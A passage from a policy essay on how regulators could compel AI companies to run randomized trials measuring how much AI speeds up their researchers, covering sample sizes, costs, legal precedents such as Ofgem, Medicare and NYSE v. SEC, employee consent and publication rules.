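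Righetti also mentions the possibility of a continuous trial that takes in new participants as new models appear. Inside a company, this could mean randomly sending one listed task in twenty to an older model all year. If the staff finished 1,000 listed tasks a month, about 50 would use the older model, and data on a new model would start to arrive on its first day. The company could not wait for a convenient moment to begin, because the trial would already be running.

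## How many tasks a trial needs and what it costs

Some tasks take much longer than others for reasons unrelated to AI, so a trial needs enough of them for these differences to average out. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the standard formula for the size of each arm when a trial has two equal arms. Doubling it, and applying it to the logarithms of task times, gives the total number of tasks:

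N = 4s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

N is the total number of tasks in both arms. The spread, s, is the standard deviation of the log times after adjusting for how long people expected each task to take. The effect, d, is the natural logarithm of the smallest speed uplift the trial should be able to detect. For a twofold uplift, d is 0.69.

The other two numbers determine how often a trial gives the wrong answer by chance. With equal arms, the standard error of the difference between the arms is 2s ÷ √N. Researchers usually treat a difference as evidence of an effect if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens in 5% of trials when AI makes no difference. But if the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all trials would miss it. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of trials would detect it, which is a common target. Setting d equal to the total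 of 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × 2s ÷ √N, and solving for N gives the formula.

### Working out the spread

METR's 2025 trial provides an estimate of s. Its interval ran from +2% to +39%, so tasks took between 1.02 and 1.39 times as long with AI. The logarithms of those numbers are 0.020 and 0.329, which are 0.31 apart. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so one standard error is about 0.079. With 246 tasks,

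s = 0.079 × √246 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.62

If tasks with the same forecast typically take two hours, a spread of 0.62 means that about two thirds of them take between 1.1 and 3.7 hours. The table shows how many tasks a trial with that spread would need.

| Speed uplift to detect | d | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 0.095 | 1,320 |
| 1.2x | 0.182 | 360 |
| 1.5x | 0.405 | 73 |
| 2x | 0.693 | 25 |

Halving d quadruples the number of tasks needed. By the same formula, METR's 246 tasks gave it an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 25%. If the true slowdown was 19%, METR had only about a 60% chance of detecting it.

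The table assumes that tasks at an AI company vary as much as METR's did. METR's tasks were mostly bug fixes and small features, averaging two hours, and research tasks may vary more. If s were 0.9, every number in the table would roughly double. The formula also treats tasks as independent and assumes that AI has about the same proportional effect on each one. If AI instead made half the tasks four times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the typical uplift would still be 2. But times in the AI arm would vary more, so the trial would need about 1.6 times as many tasks for the same precision.

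Forecasts of how long each task will take reduce s. In METR's trial, they correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. If the correlation is similar for log times, forecasts account for about 36% of the variation, and a trial without them would need about one and a half times as many tasks. A company could therefore save a lot of work by asking its staff for careful forecasts.

Some tasks will also produce no data. Besides the 13 tasks that METR's developers failed to finish, Becker and colleagues report 24 that developers dropped on purpose, mostly because they proved too hard or no longer mattered. Together, these made up about 13% of the tasks. Hickey and colleagues recommend dividing the required number by the share expected to remain, which would raise 360 tasks to about 410. The extra tasks restore the lost precision but don't remove any bias caused by the missing ones.

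Very small trials need slightly more tasks than the formula gives, because it relies on an approximation that works best with large samples. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* suggests increasing the sample slightly, so 28 tasks would be safer than 25. The stricter standard of proof in *Principles and Guidelines*, a false-positive rate of one in 200 instead of one in 20, replaces 1.96 with 2.81 in the formula and raises every number in the table by about 70%.

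### Detecting an uplift and measuring it

A trial of 25 tasks can probably detect a twofold uplift, but it can't estimate its size precisely. If the result were exactly 2, the confidence interval would run from 1.2 to 3.3. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, a guide for surgeons, gives the rule used here. The interval extends in each direction by about 0.7 times the difference that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting. For a twofold uplift, that is 0.7 × 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), or about 0.49 on the logarithmic scale.

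To measure the uplift to within about 10%, a regulator would choose N so that the interval extends by log 1.1 in each direction:

N = 4s² × 1.96² ÷ (log 1.1)² ≈ 650

This formula doesn't include the size of the uplift, so measuring an uplift this precisely takes 650 tasks whether it is twofold or tenfold. For a twofold uplift, that is 26 times as many tasks as detecting it takes. In a similar example from *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 people per group, but measuring a difference to within a fifth of a standard deviation takes 193.

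A small uplift can take more tasks to detect than to measure. Detecting an uplift of 1.1 takes 1,320 tasks, twice as many as measuring it to within 10%. Metcalfe (2011) explains in *Holding onto power* that choosing a sample size to give a confidence interval of a certain width leaves only a 50% chance of detecting an effect of the size that matters. A trial of 650 tasks would therefore miss a true uplift of 1.1 about half the time. But detecting the large uplifts that concern regulators takes far fewer tasks.

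To find out whether uplift has passed 2x, a regulator needs to detect a difference from 2 rather than from no uplift, so d becomes the logarithm of half the true uplift. If the true uplift is 3, the trial has to detect a ratio of 1.5, which takes 73 tasks. A true uplift of 2.4 would take 360 tasks, 2.2 would take 1,320, and 2.05 would take about 20,000, which is more than any company could supply. A regulator could therefore cheaply identify companies far above or below the threshold, but no affordable trial could settle a close case.

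The rule would have to cover the case where the interval includes 2. If new safeguards applied only when the whole interval lay above 2, companies would have a reason to run small, noisy trials. A company whose true uplift is 3 would have a 63% chance of avoiding the safeguards with a trial of 25 tasks, because the estimate would have to exceed about 3.25 to trigger them. With 650 tasks, it would almost certainly have to adopt them. If the safeguards instead applied unless the whole interval lay below 2, a company with a low uplift would have a reason to pay for a larger trial.

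More precision also has limited value if the regulator mainly cares about the overall pace of research. If researchers are 3 times as fast, the overall speedup could be anywhere from 1.55 to 2.16, because the exponent in Kwa's formula is uncertain. Measuring the researcher speedup to within 25% takes about 120 tasks, and that measurement error alone would put the overall speedup between 1.62 and 2.07. Using 650 tasks would narrow that range to between 1.74 and 1.93 but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty in the exponent, so 120 tasks would probably be enough for this purpose.

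### Why 800 tasks left the answer open

METR's second trial had more than 800 tasks but couldn't establish whether AI saved any time. The formula predicts an interval of about 9% in each direction for 800 tasks. METR's intervals were wider, partly because it reported returning developers and new recruits separately. Their intervals are about as wide as the formula predicts for 74 tasks and 380 tasks, respectively.

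That makes roughly 450 tasks, far fewer than 800, so the times probably varied more than in 2025. The two intervals would fit 800 tasks if s were about 0.82. This is plausible because the second trial covered a wider range of projects and some developers found it hard to time their work with agents.

But the main problem was that the measured effect was small. Averaging METR's two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a time saving of about 6%, which matches TFD's estimate for the whole sample. The interval runs from 16% less time to 5% more. Even with the spread seen in 2025, a trial would need more than 3,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 6% saving. If AI had made these developers twice as fast, the same amount of data would have given an interval of about 1.8 to 2.2 times their speed without AI, which is narrow enough to show a clear speedup.

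More tasks would not have removed the bias caused by developers holding some tasks back. With 10,000 tasks chosen in the same way, METR's estimate would have had a narrow confidence interval but would still have been too low.

### The price of 650 tasks

Suppose an AI company wants to measure its uplift to within 10%, and its tasks take 4 hours with AI and 12 without. It assigns staff to do 325 of the 650 tasks without AI. Each of those takes 8 extra hours, so the company loses 2,600 staff hours, about 15 months of one person's work. The other 325 add almost no work because staff would have done them with AI anyway.

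Employee pay gives a rough estimate of what those hours cost. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that the average Anthropic employee costs the company $106,920 a month, including stock. With a 40-hour week, that is about $617 an hour, so the lost hours cost $1.6 million. Randomizing whole teams would require about five times as many tasks, so the company would lose 13,000 hours, worth $8 million.

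These prices use the average for all of Anthropic's staff, and researchers probably cost more. If they cost three times as much, the lost hours come to $4.8 million, or $24 million with whole teams. People who work longer weeks cost less per hour. The company would also save about $100,000 by leaving AI out of 325 four-hour tasks, at the $600 a day that OpenAI's median researcher was using in August.

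METR's first trial was much cheaper. METR had 143 hours of recordings labelled, which was 29% of the time developers spent on the tasks, so they spent about 490 hours in total. At $150 an hour, that cost about $74,000. METR had to pay for every hour, with or without AI, but the total was lower because its tasks were short and its participants were cheaper than researchers at an AI company.

Running the trial costs money too. METR held a half-hour introductory call with each developer, up to four check-ins and an exit interview of up to an hour. Including the time to list tasks, this took each participant less than five hours. If 130 researchers did five tasks each, the same overhead would come to at most 650 hours, or $400,000. Having 40 researchers do about 16 tasks each would reduce that to $120,000, but the sample would be less representative of the staff.

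A trial also needs staff to sample the tasks, check the hours and analyse the results. If this took four people six months at Anthropic's average pay, it would cost $2.6 million, more than the cost of the research time lost in a trial that randomizes tasks. Outside staff might be cheaper, but people who can run such trials are scarce. Much of the work would be labelling recordings. Labelling the same share as METR did would mean watching about 1,500 hours of confidential research, so the company could hardly send the recordings to an ordinary labelling service.

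Pay may also understate what a researcher's time is worth to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives a revenue per employee that works out to about $3,200 per working hour. At that rate, the lost hours would cost about $8 million, or $41 million with whole teams. But this rate is the whole company's revenue divided by its staff, so it doesn't show what one more hour of research would earn.

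Delaying a release could cost more than any of this. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. If a trial held up a model that would have raised revenue by 1%, each day of delay would cost $1.8 million, more than the pay for all 2,600 lost hours. An outsider could reduce this risk by leaving out tasks that were holding up a release, but AI may matter most on those tasks, so the company should have to list the ones left out.

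### As AI gets better

METR already calls randomized trials very expensive, and expects that they might become more so as AI improves, because the control arm's work without AI would take relatively more effort. How quickly they become more expensive depends on which tasks the trial uses. The table shows the hours lost in a trial of 650 tasks, first if the tasks always take 12 hours without AI, and then if people take on larger tasks as AI improves, so that a task always takes 4 hours with AI.

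| Speed uplift | Hours lost if tasks take 12 hours without AI | Hours lost if tasks take 4 hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1,950 | 1,300 |
| 3x | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| 5x | 3,120 | 5,200 |
| 10x | 3,510 | 11,700 |

If the trial keeps using the same old tasks, the loss can never exceed 3,900 hours, because each task done without AI takes only 12 hours, and AI can't save more time than that. The loss has no such limit if the tasks are drawn from current work. At an uplift of 10, a task that takes half a day with AI takes a week without it.

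The hours lost to checking a threshold don't have to rise in the same way, because larger uplifts are easier to detect. If the true uplift were 10 and the threshold 2, a trial of 20 tasks would almost certainly show that the company was above the threshold. Ten of those tasks would take 36 extra hours each, or only 360 hours in total. The growing loss of hours is mainly a problem for a regulator that insists on measuring a large uplift precisely.

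A company can also save hours by making the control arm smaller. If only a fifth of the tasks go without AI, the trial needs about 1,020 tasks instead of 650 for the same precision, but the control arm shrinks from 325 tasks to about 200. The loss falls from 2,600 hours to about 1,600. Each further cut to the no-AI share would save less, because the trial needs at least 163 tasks without AI however many it has with AI. If the company has enough tasks, adding more to the AI arm only requires forecasting and recording their hours.

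Letting the control arm use an older model would save more hours. If the new model is 1.8 times as fast as the old one, as in METR's fixed-task pilot, a task that takes 4 hours with the new model takes 7.2 with the old. The company would lose about 1,040 hours, but it would learn only how much the new model adds over the old one.

### Large and small developers

A developer the size of Anthropic could easily afford this. The 13,000 lost hours would cost $8 million in pay. Nolan puts Anthropic's operating expenses for the third quarter at $17.5 billion, or about $8 million an hour. A large company would have a weak case for objecting to the cost in pay, but it might reasonably object to the disruption or to showing its research to outsiders.

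A trial needs as many tasks at a small company as at a large one, so the burden on each researcher is heavier at the small company.

| Research staff | Hours lost per person, tasks randomized | Hours lost per person, teams randomized |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| 200 | 13 | 65 |
| 50 | 52 | 260 |

With 50 researchers, randomizing tasks would add more than a week of work for each person, and randomizing teams would add six and a half weeks. The trial itself would last longer, because these figures count only the extra hours. The 3,250 tasks in a trial that randomizes teams would take 26,000 hours in total, or three months of work for all 50 researchers, and by then the company would probably have a new model.

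A small developer wouldn't have enough researchers to run a trial that randomizes whole teams. The fivefold penalty assumes 80 tasks per team, so 3,250 tasks would need about 41 teams. At eight people per team, that is more than 300 researchers. The fixed costs would also be a burden, since the $2.6 million for staff to run the trial would be 5% of a $50 million yearly budget.

A developer's size can also change quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes, and 5,300 in September 2026. With 940 employees, the same trial would have taken more than five times as large a share of staff time.

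Small developers could pool their trials, as Hickey and colleagues suggest for medical centres that cannot recruit enough patients. Ten companies could contribute 65 tasks each and share the staff who run the trial. Together they would measure the average uplift to within about 10% if AI helped all of them equally, but each company's own result would be accurate only to within about 35%. A regulator would learn little about any one company from the average.

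For a single small company, it would make more sense to test only whether its uplift is far above the threshold. A trial of 73 tasks would have an 80% chance of distinguishing an uplift of 3 from one of 2. With tasks of 4 and 12 hours, the company would lose about 290 staff hours, or six hours for each of 50 researchers. If the interval still included 2, the regulator could decide whether a larger trial was worthwhile.

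## Whether a regulator could order such trials

A regulator would need legal power to order an AI company to run even a 73-task trial. Many laws require companies to hand over information they already have, but far fewer require them to run experiments, and none of the main AI laws clearly does.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers some of what AI companies do internally. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The developer also chooses how to assess the risk, so it could run a randomized trial, but the law doesn't require one.

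Faster research doesn't in itself count as a catastrophic risk under the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's definition includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Both state laws require companies to report safety evaluations publicly, as Paskov and colleagues note, but neither requires companies to put staff in a control group.

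The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, lists human uplift studies as an example evaluation method.

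The Commission could therefore argue that a trial on the developer's own staff is the state of the art for assessing the risk of automated AI research. It would probably struggle to win that argument, because uplift studies are only one of the Code's examples and METR no longer trusts its original method. Article 92 also gives the Commission access to the model but not to the people who work with it. Toner and colleagues add that the Act may not apply to a company's internal use of AI outside the EU, where the largest American developers do most of their research.

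The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. But the programme would test AI systems, not the productivity of the people using them.

Toner and colleagues also mention the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, as an existing way to make companies share information privately with the US government. It lets the president require reports, inspect records and take testimony. Those powers suit a regulator that wants to see a company's logs. But a trial would produce new information by changing how people work for days or weeks, and a power to require reports probably doesn't extend that far.

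### Letters to energy customers

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has had an explicit power to order randomized trials. In 2016 the UK's competition authority found that many households were paying too much for energy because they rarely changed tariff, and that suppliers had little incentive to encourage them to. It recommended that Ofgem test different ways of prompting households to switch, and that suppliers be required to take part. Ofgem made participation a condition of suppliers' licences in March 2017.

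Ofgem's *Implementation of Standard Licence Condition 32A* (2017) gives the full text of the condition. Ofgem could set the trial's method and timetable, appoint an outsider to give suppliers instructions, and demand the underlying data. It could also tell a supplier not to follow other licence rules that interfered with the trial.

The condition also limited Ofgem, which had to publish its criteria for choosing suppliers before it could order anything, and then give at least a month's notice. The power would lapse at the end of 2022 unless Ofgem consulted on extending it. Ofgem added this expiry date after suppliers and others complained about cost and disruption.

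Most of the 20 organisations that responded to Ofgem's consultation broadly supported the power, though many wanted Ofgem to seek volunteers first. Some feared that a successful prompt would cost them customers. Ofgem promised to keep trials no larger than necessary and to spread the burden, but said that commercial harm was not a valid reason to avoid a trial.

Ofgem first used the power in June 2017. In *Standard condition 32A* (2017), a letter published without the company's name, it told a supplier to carry out some activities and refrain from others as part of a trial. *Harnessing behavioural insights to encourage consumer engagement in the British energy market*, by Tyers, Sweeney and Moon, describes the full experiment, which covered nearly 140,000 customers of two suppliers. Some customers got a letter listing three cheaper tariffs from other companies. Within 30 days, 1.0% of those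 who got no letter had switched tariff, compared with 2.4% of those whose letter carried Ofgem's branding and 3.4% of those whose letter carried their own supplier's. Tyers and colleagues, one of whom had managed the trial at Ofgem, think it "highly unlikely" that any supplier would have volunteered.

Because their full customer lists were commercially sensitive, the suppliers did not have to share them and drew the random samples themselves. Ofgem gave them detailed instructions and checked that the samples resembled the customers they came from. It also kept the two suppliers' own tariffs off the letters, so that neither could launch an unusually cheap one to keep its customers.

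Ofgem (2019) reports five more trials, all under the same power, with three suppliers. Customers got a series of letters offering an exclusive tariff and help with switching. In the three main trials, between 24% and 30% of customers switched after letters from their own supplier, compared with 3% to 5% of those who got no letters. After the first of these trials, Utility Week quoted the trade body Energy UK, which welcomed easier switching but warned that the regulator must also keep suppliers' business models sustainable.

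Ofgem had said it would try not to choose the same supplier twice in quick succession. But it ordered the supplier from the first of these five trials to take part in two more that year, because it had follow-up questions about that supplier's customers. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to choose from, so the same few would have to take part every time.

A productivity trial would also be harder to police. Once an energy supplier had posted the letters, it could do little to change the result, because households decided whether to switch. An AI company ordered to run a trial would have more influence over the result, because its own employees would produce it.

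### Hospitals in randomly chosen cities

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, began a much larger compulsory experiment in 2016. For a hip or knee replacement, it normally pays the hospital, the surgeon and the providers of follow-up care separately. In the experiment, it set a single price for the operation and all care until 90 days after the patient left hospital. A hospital that spent less than this could keep the difference. After the first year, a hospital that spent more could have to repay part of the excess.

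*Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) reports that Medicare randomly assigned whole metropolitan areas, leaving 67 under the new model and 104 under the old one after exclusions. Eligible hospitals in the 67 areas had to take part. The new model reduced the cost of care by about $800 per patient, or 3%, mainly because fewer patients went on to nursing facilities and similar institutions. Einav and colleagues found no sign that care got worse. Medicare saved nothing in this period because it had set the new prices close to what it would have paid anyway.

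In September 2016, 179 members of Congress, led by Representative Tom Price, signed a letter that called compulsory participation unethical and unauthorized. Price then became health secretary and led an effort to undo compulsory models. In December 2017 Medicare cancelled two others and made this one voluntary in 33 of the 67 areas.

Only 73 of the 279 hospitals that now had a choice stayed. Einav and colleagues had seen how all of them behaved when participation was compulsory, so they could compare those that stayed with those that left. Hospitals that had reduced their costs most were more likely to stay, as a regulator would hope, but whether a hospital's costs had been low to begin with mattered more.

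Suppose Medicare's price is $25,000. A hospital whose patients cost $22,000 each will stay, because it gains $3,000 per patient without changing anything. A hospital whose patients cost $28,000 each could cut that to $27,000, but it will leave because it would still lose $2,000 per patient. Medicare then pays the first hospital more for the same care and loses the second hospital's saving. An AI company that already expected a convenient result would likewise find it easy to volunteer for a productivity trial.

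CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, later defended requiring hospitals to take part, saying it had tested the model on many kinds of hospitals, not only on highly motivated volunteers. According to CMS, the model remained compulsory for most hospitals in the other 34 areas until it ended in December 2024. CMS's *CJR Seventh Evaluation Report Executive Summary* estimates that the model saved Medicare $112.7 million over its sixth and seventh performance years, after CMS changed how it set the prices. The early results had shown no saving for Medicare, so an experiment that stopped after two years would have missed these later savings.

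CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement (CJR) Third Annual Evaluation Report* gives section 1115A of the Social Security Act as the legal basis for CJR. That section requires the government to test new ways of paying for care, and it prevents courts from reviewing which models the government tests and which organisations it selects. But it does not explicitly say that participation can be compulsory, which gave critics grounds to object. A law for AI trials would need to say whether developers can be compelled to take part.

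### Drug trials after approval

Since 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to order a company to run a clinical trial of a drug already on sale. Section 505(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act limits this power to serious safety risks. Before ordering a trial, the FDA must find that reports of side effects and its own monitoring would not be enough, and that a less demanding study would not be either.

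A law on AI could set similar conditions. The regulator would have to explain why it could not learn what it needed from a company's logs, staff surveys and test scores. It would often have a good explanation if it needed to know how much AI had sped up research.

The FDA has also used its power to make competitors run matching trials. In 2011 it ordered AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and Novartis to test long-acting beta-agonists, a class of asthma drugs that earlier evidence suggested might cause deaths. The companies had to compare patients who took one of the drugs and an inhaled steroid with patients who took the steroid alone. The companies ran their own trials, but the designs were similar enough for researchers to pool the results.

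Among the 36,010 teenagers and adults in the pooled analysis, those who took the combination had no significant increase in serious asthma-related events and had fewer asthma attacks. The FDA removed its most prominent warning from the combined products in December 2017. Novartis had stopped its trial early after it decided to stop selling its drug in the United States.

This shows that rival companies can run comparable trials when ordered to, but the new label came more than six years after the order. The FDA could wait because the drugs stayed the same. The companies also had a strong reason to cooperate, since a good result would remove a warning that discouraged doctors from prescribing their products.

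Ofgem, Medicare and the FDA each had leverage over the organizations involved before ordering any experiment. Energy suppliers need a licence, hospitals depend on Medicare's payments, and drug companies need approval to sell their drugs. AI developers in the United States need no comparable licence to develop a model or use it internally, so a regulator would have to rely more on penalties.

### The experiment a court stopped

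The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also had considerable power over the companies it regulated, but a court still stopped one of its experiments. Stock exchanges often charge one side of a trade a fee and pay the other side a rebate. The SEC worried that rebates might lead brokers to send orders to the exchange that paid them best, even if their customers would do better elsewhere.

In December 2018 the SEC adopted a pilot of up to two years that would lower the cap on fees for 730 stocks, ban rebates for another 730, and leave the rest as a control group. The New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and Cboe sued, and in June 2020 a federal appeals court in Washington struck the pilot down in *NYSE v. SEC*.

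The SEC had admitted that it did not know what effect fees and rebates had, and wanted to use the pilot to find out. The court held that the SEC's general power to make rules did not cover such a pilot. Congress had let the SEC regulate for certain purposes, but had not let it impose costly requirements on companies just to learn whether there was a problem to regulate.

An AI regulator would be in the same position, because it would order a trial to find out how much AI speeds up research. A general power to make rules about AI safety would therefore be a weak basis for the order, and it has become weaker since 2024, when the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Ofgem's licence condition and section 1115A are much safer models because they authorise testing directly.

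Relaxing a rule for a random group is easier to defend than imposing a new burden on one. In 2005 the SEC suspended restrictions on short selling (betting that a price will fall) for about a thousand stocks and compared them with others. An AI regulator could try something similar by excusing companies that ran a trial from another reporting duty, but it would then be relying on volunteers again.

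### Staff who have not volunteered

In practice, an order to a company is also an order to its employees. A slow week without AI could hurt a researcher at her next performance review, though it would put her in no physical danger. Screen recordings could also capture a message to her doctor or union representative.

In the United States, federal rules on research with human participants apply to studies that government agencies conduct, fund or regulate. These rules normally require informed consent and let participants withdraw without penalty. If the company's researchers had these rights, they could refuse to take part even in a trial the company had been ordered to run, and those who relied most on AI could leave it.

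An ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm people's rights. A productivity trial might qualify. A company could also argue that it was only measuring its own operations, which might not count as research under the rules. A statute should settle whether the trials need consent, because otherwise ethics boards at different companies could reach different answers and the trials would no longer be alike.

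The Medicare experiment avoided much of this difficulty because the federal rules exempt many studies of public benefit programmes and patients could still choose their hospital. A trial of private employees would not qualify for that exemption.

Asking European staff for consent would not solve the problem either, because European data protection authorities rarely consider an employee's consent to her employer valid, since she may fear the consequences of refusing. A company can process personal data without consent if the law obliges it to, but under EU data protection rules that must be the law of the EU or a member state, so an order from California would not count. The company would have to argue that its legitimate interest in complying outweighed its employees' privacy, and a European regulator might disagree.

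In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and the council has a say over technology that can monitor their performance, such as screen recording. This right doesn't apply where a statute already settles the matter, so a detailed German or EU law would leave less to negotiate than a foreign order would. If the trial left out European staff, a company could influence its result by choosing where to put its teams.

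Some employees would need an exemption everywhere. A researcher with a hand injury might dictate her code to an AI model, and one with dyslexia might use a model to check her writing. If the tool is an accommodation for a disability, taking it away could break US disability law. These exemptions would be few, but the people who got them might benefit from AI more than most, so the company should report how many it granted.

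### Who may see the results

A productivity trial would produce some very sensitive records. A competitor could learn from the list of tasks alone which training methods a company was working on, and the recordings would show how the company carried them out. The final speedup, its uncertainty interval and the number of tasks reveal far less, so a law could treat them differently.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* already makes a distinction of this kind. Companies send the state confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments, which the public cannot obtain through a records request. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they can remove material from it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The developer decides what to remove, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.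 For a compulsory trial, the regulator should make the final decision on what to remove after hearing the company's objections.

Ofgem had to consider suppliers' views before it published information about them. Tyers and colleagues could report the results in detail but had to call the companies Supplier A and Supplier B and leave out their exact market shares. Anonymity would protect AI companies much less, because there are so few that readers could often identify them. Anonymous results would also be of no use if the public wanted to know whether a particular company had passed a threshold.

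Without a duty to publish, many results would probably stay private. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with specialists, three were not expected to be published, because of security or proprietary concerns.

The rules on publication need to be in place before the trial starts. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets in data a pesticide company had given to the government could be the company's property under the Constitution. The government might owe compensation if it had promised to keep the data secret and then disclosed it, but it owed none for data the company had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A regulator that promised complete secrecy to get a trial started could therefore have to compensate the developer for publishing even the main result.

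### What a statute would need

A workable law would need at least the following terms.

1. The regulator may order a company to assign its own staff's tasks at random, and it may do so to find out whether further rules are needed. Without those words, a US court could apply *NYSE v. SEC*.
2. Before each order, the regulator explains in writing why the company's existing records cannot answer the question. This is the FDA's test, and it would discourage trials that nobody needs.
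3. The law states which companies it covers and how often the regulator may order a trial. Ofgem could promise to rotate among suppliers, but an AI regulator would have to limit the total burden on each company instead.
4. The company gets about a month's notice and can object to the plan during that time. A court challenge should not delay the trial unless the court says so, because even a short case could outlast the tools in question.
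5. An outside organisation draws the names and tasks, keeps the recordings and analyses the data. The company pays for this but does not choose the organisation. The organisation's staff cannot take jobs at any of the companies for a set period afterwards.
6. Managers never see an individual's times or recordings, and cannot use the trial to decide anyone's pay, promotion or dismissal. Employees can report pressure from managers directly to the regulator.
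7. The regulator publishes each company's main result, its interval, and the number of people and tasks left out. The outside organisation deletes the recordings after a fixed period, once the regulator has had time to check the analysis.
8. Refusing costs more than complying. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At Anthropic's average pay, a trial of 650 tasks could cost about $4.2 million in lost research time and staff to run it, so a company that faced a single $1 million fine would save money by refusing. If the regulator uses a threshold, the law could instead treat a company that refuses as having passed it.
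9. The power expires after a few years unless the legislature renews it. Ofgem could extend its own power after a consultation, but an AI regulator should have to show legislators what the trials had found and whether it had used the results.
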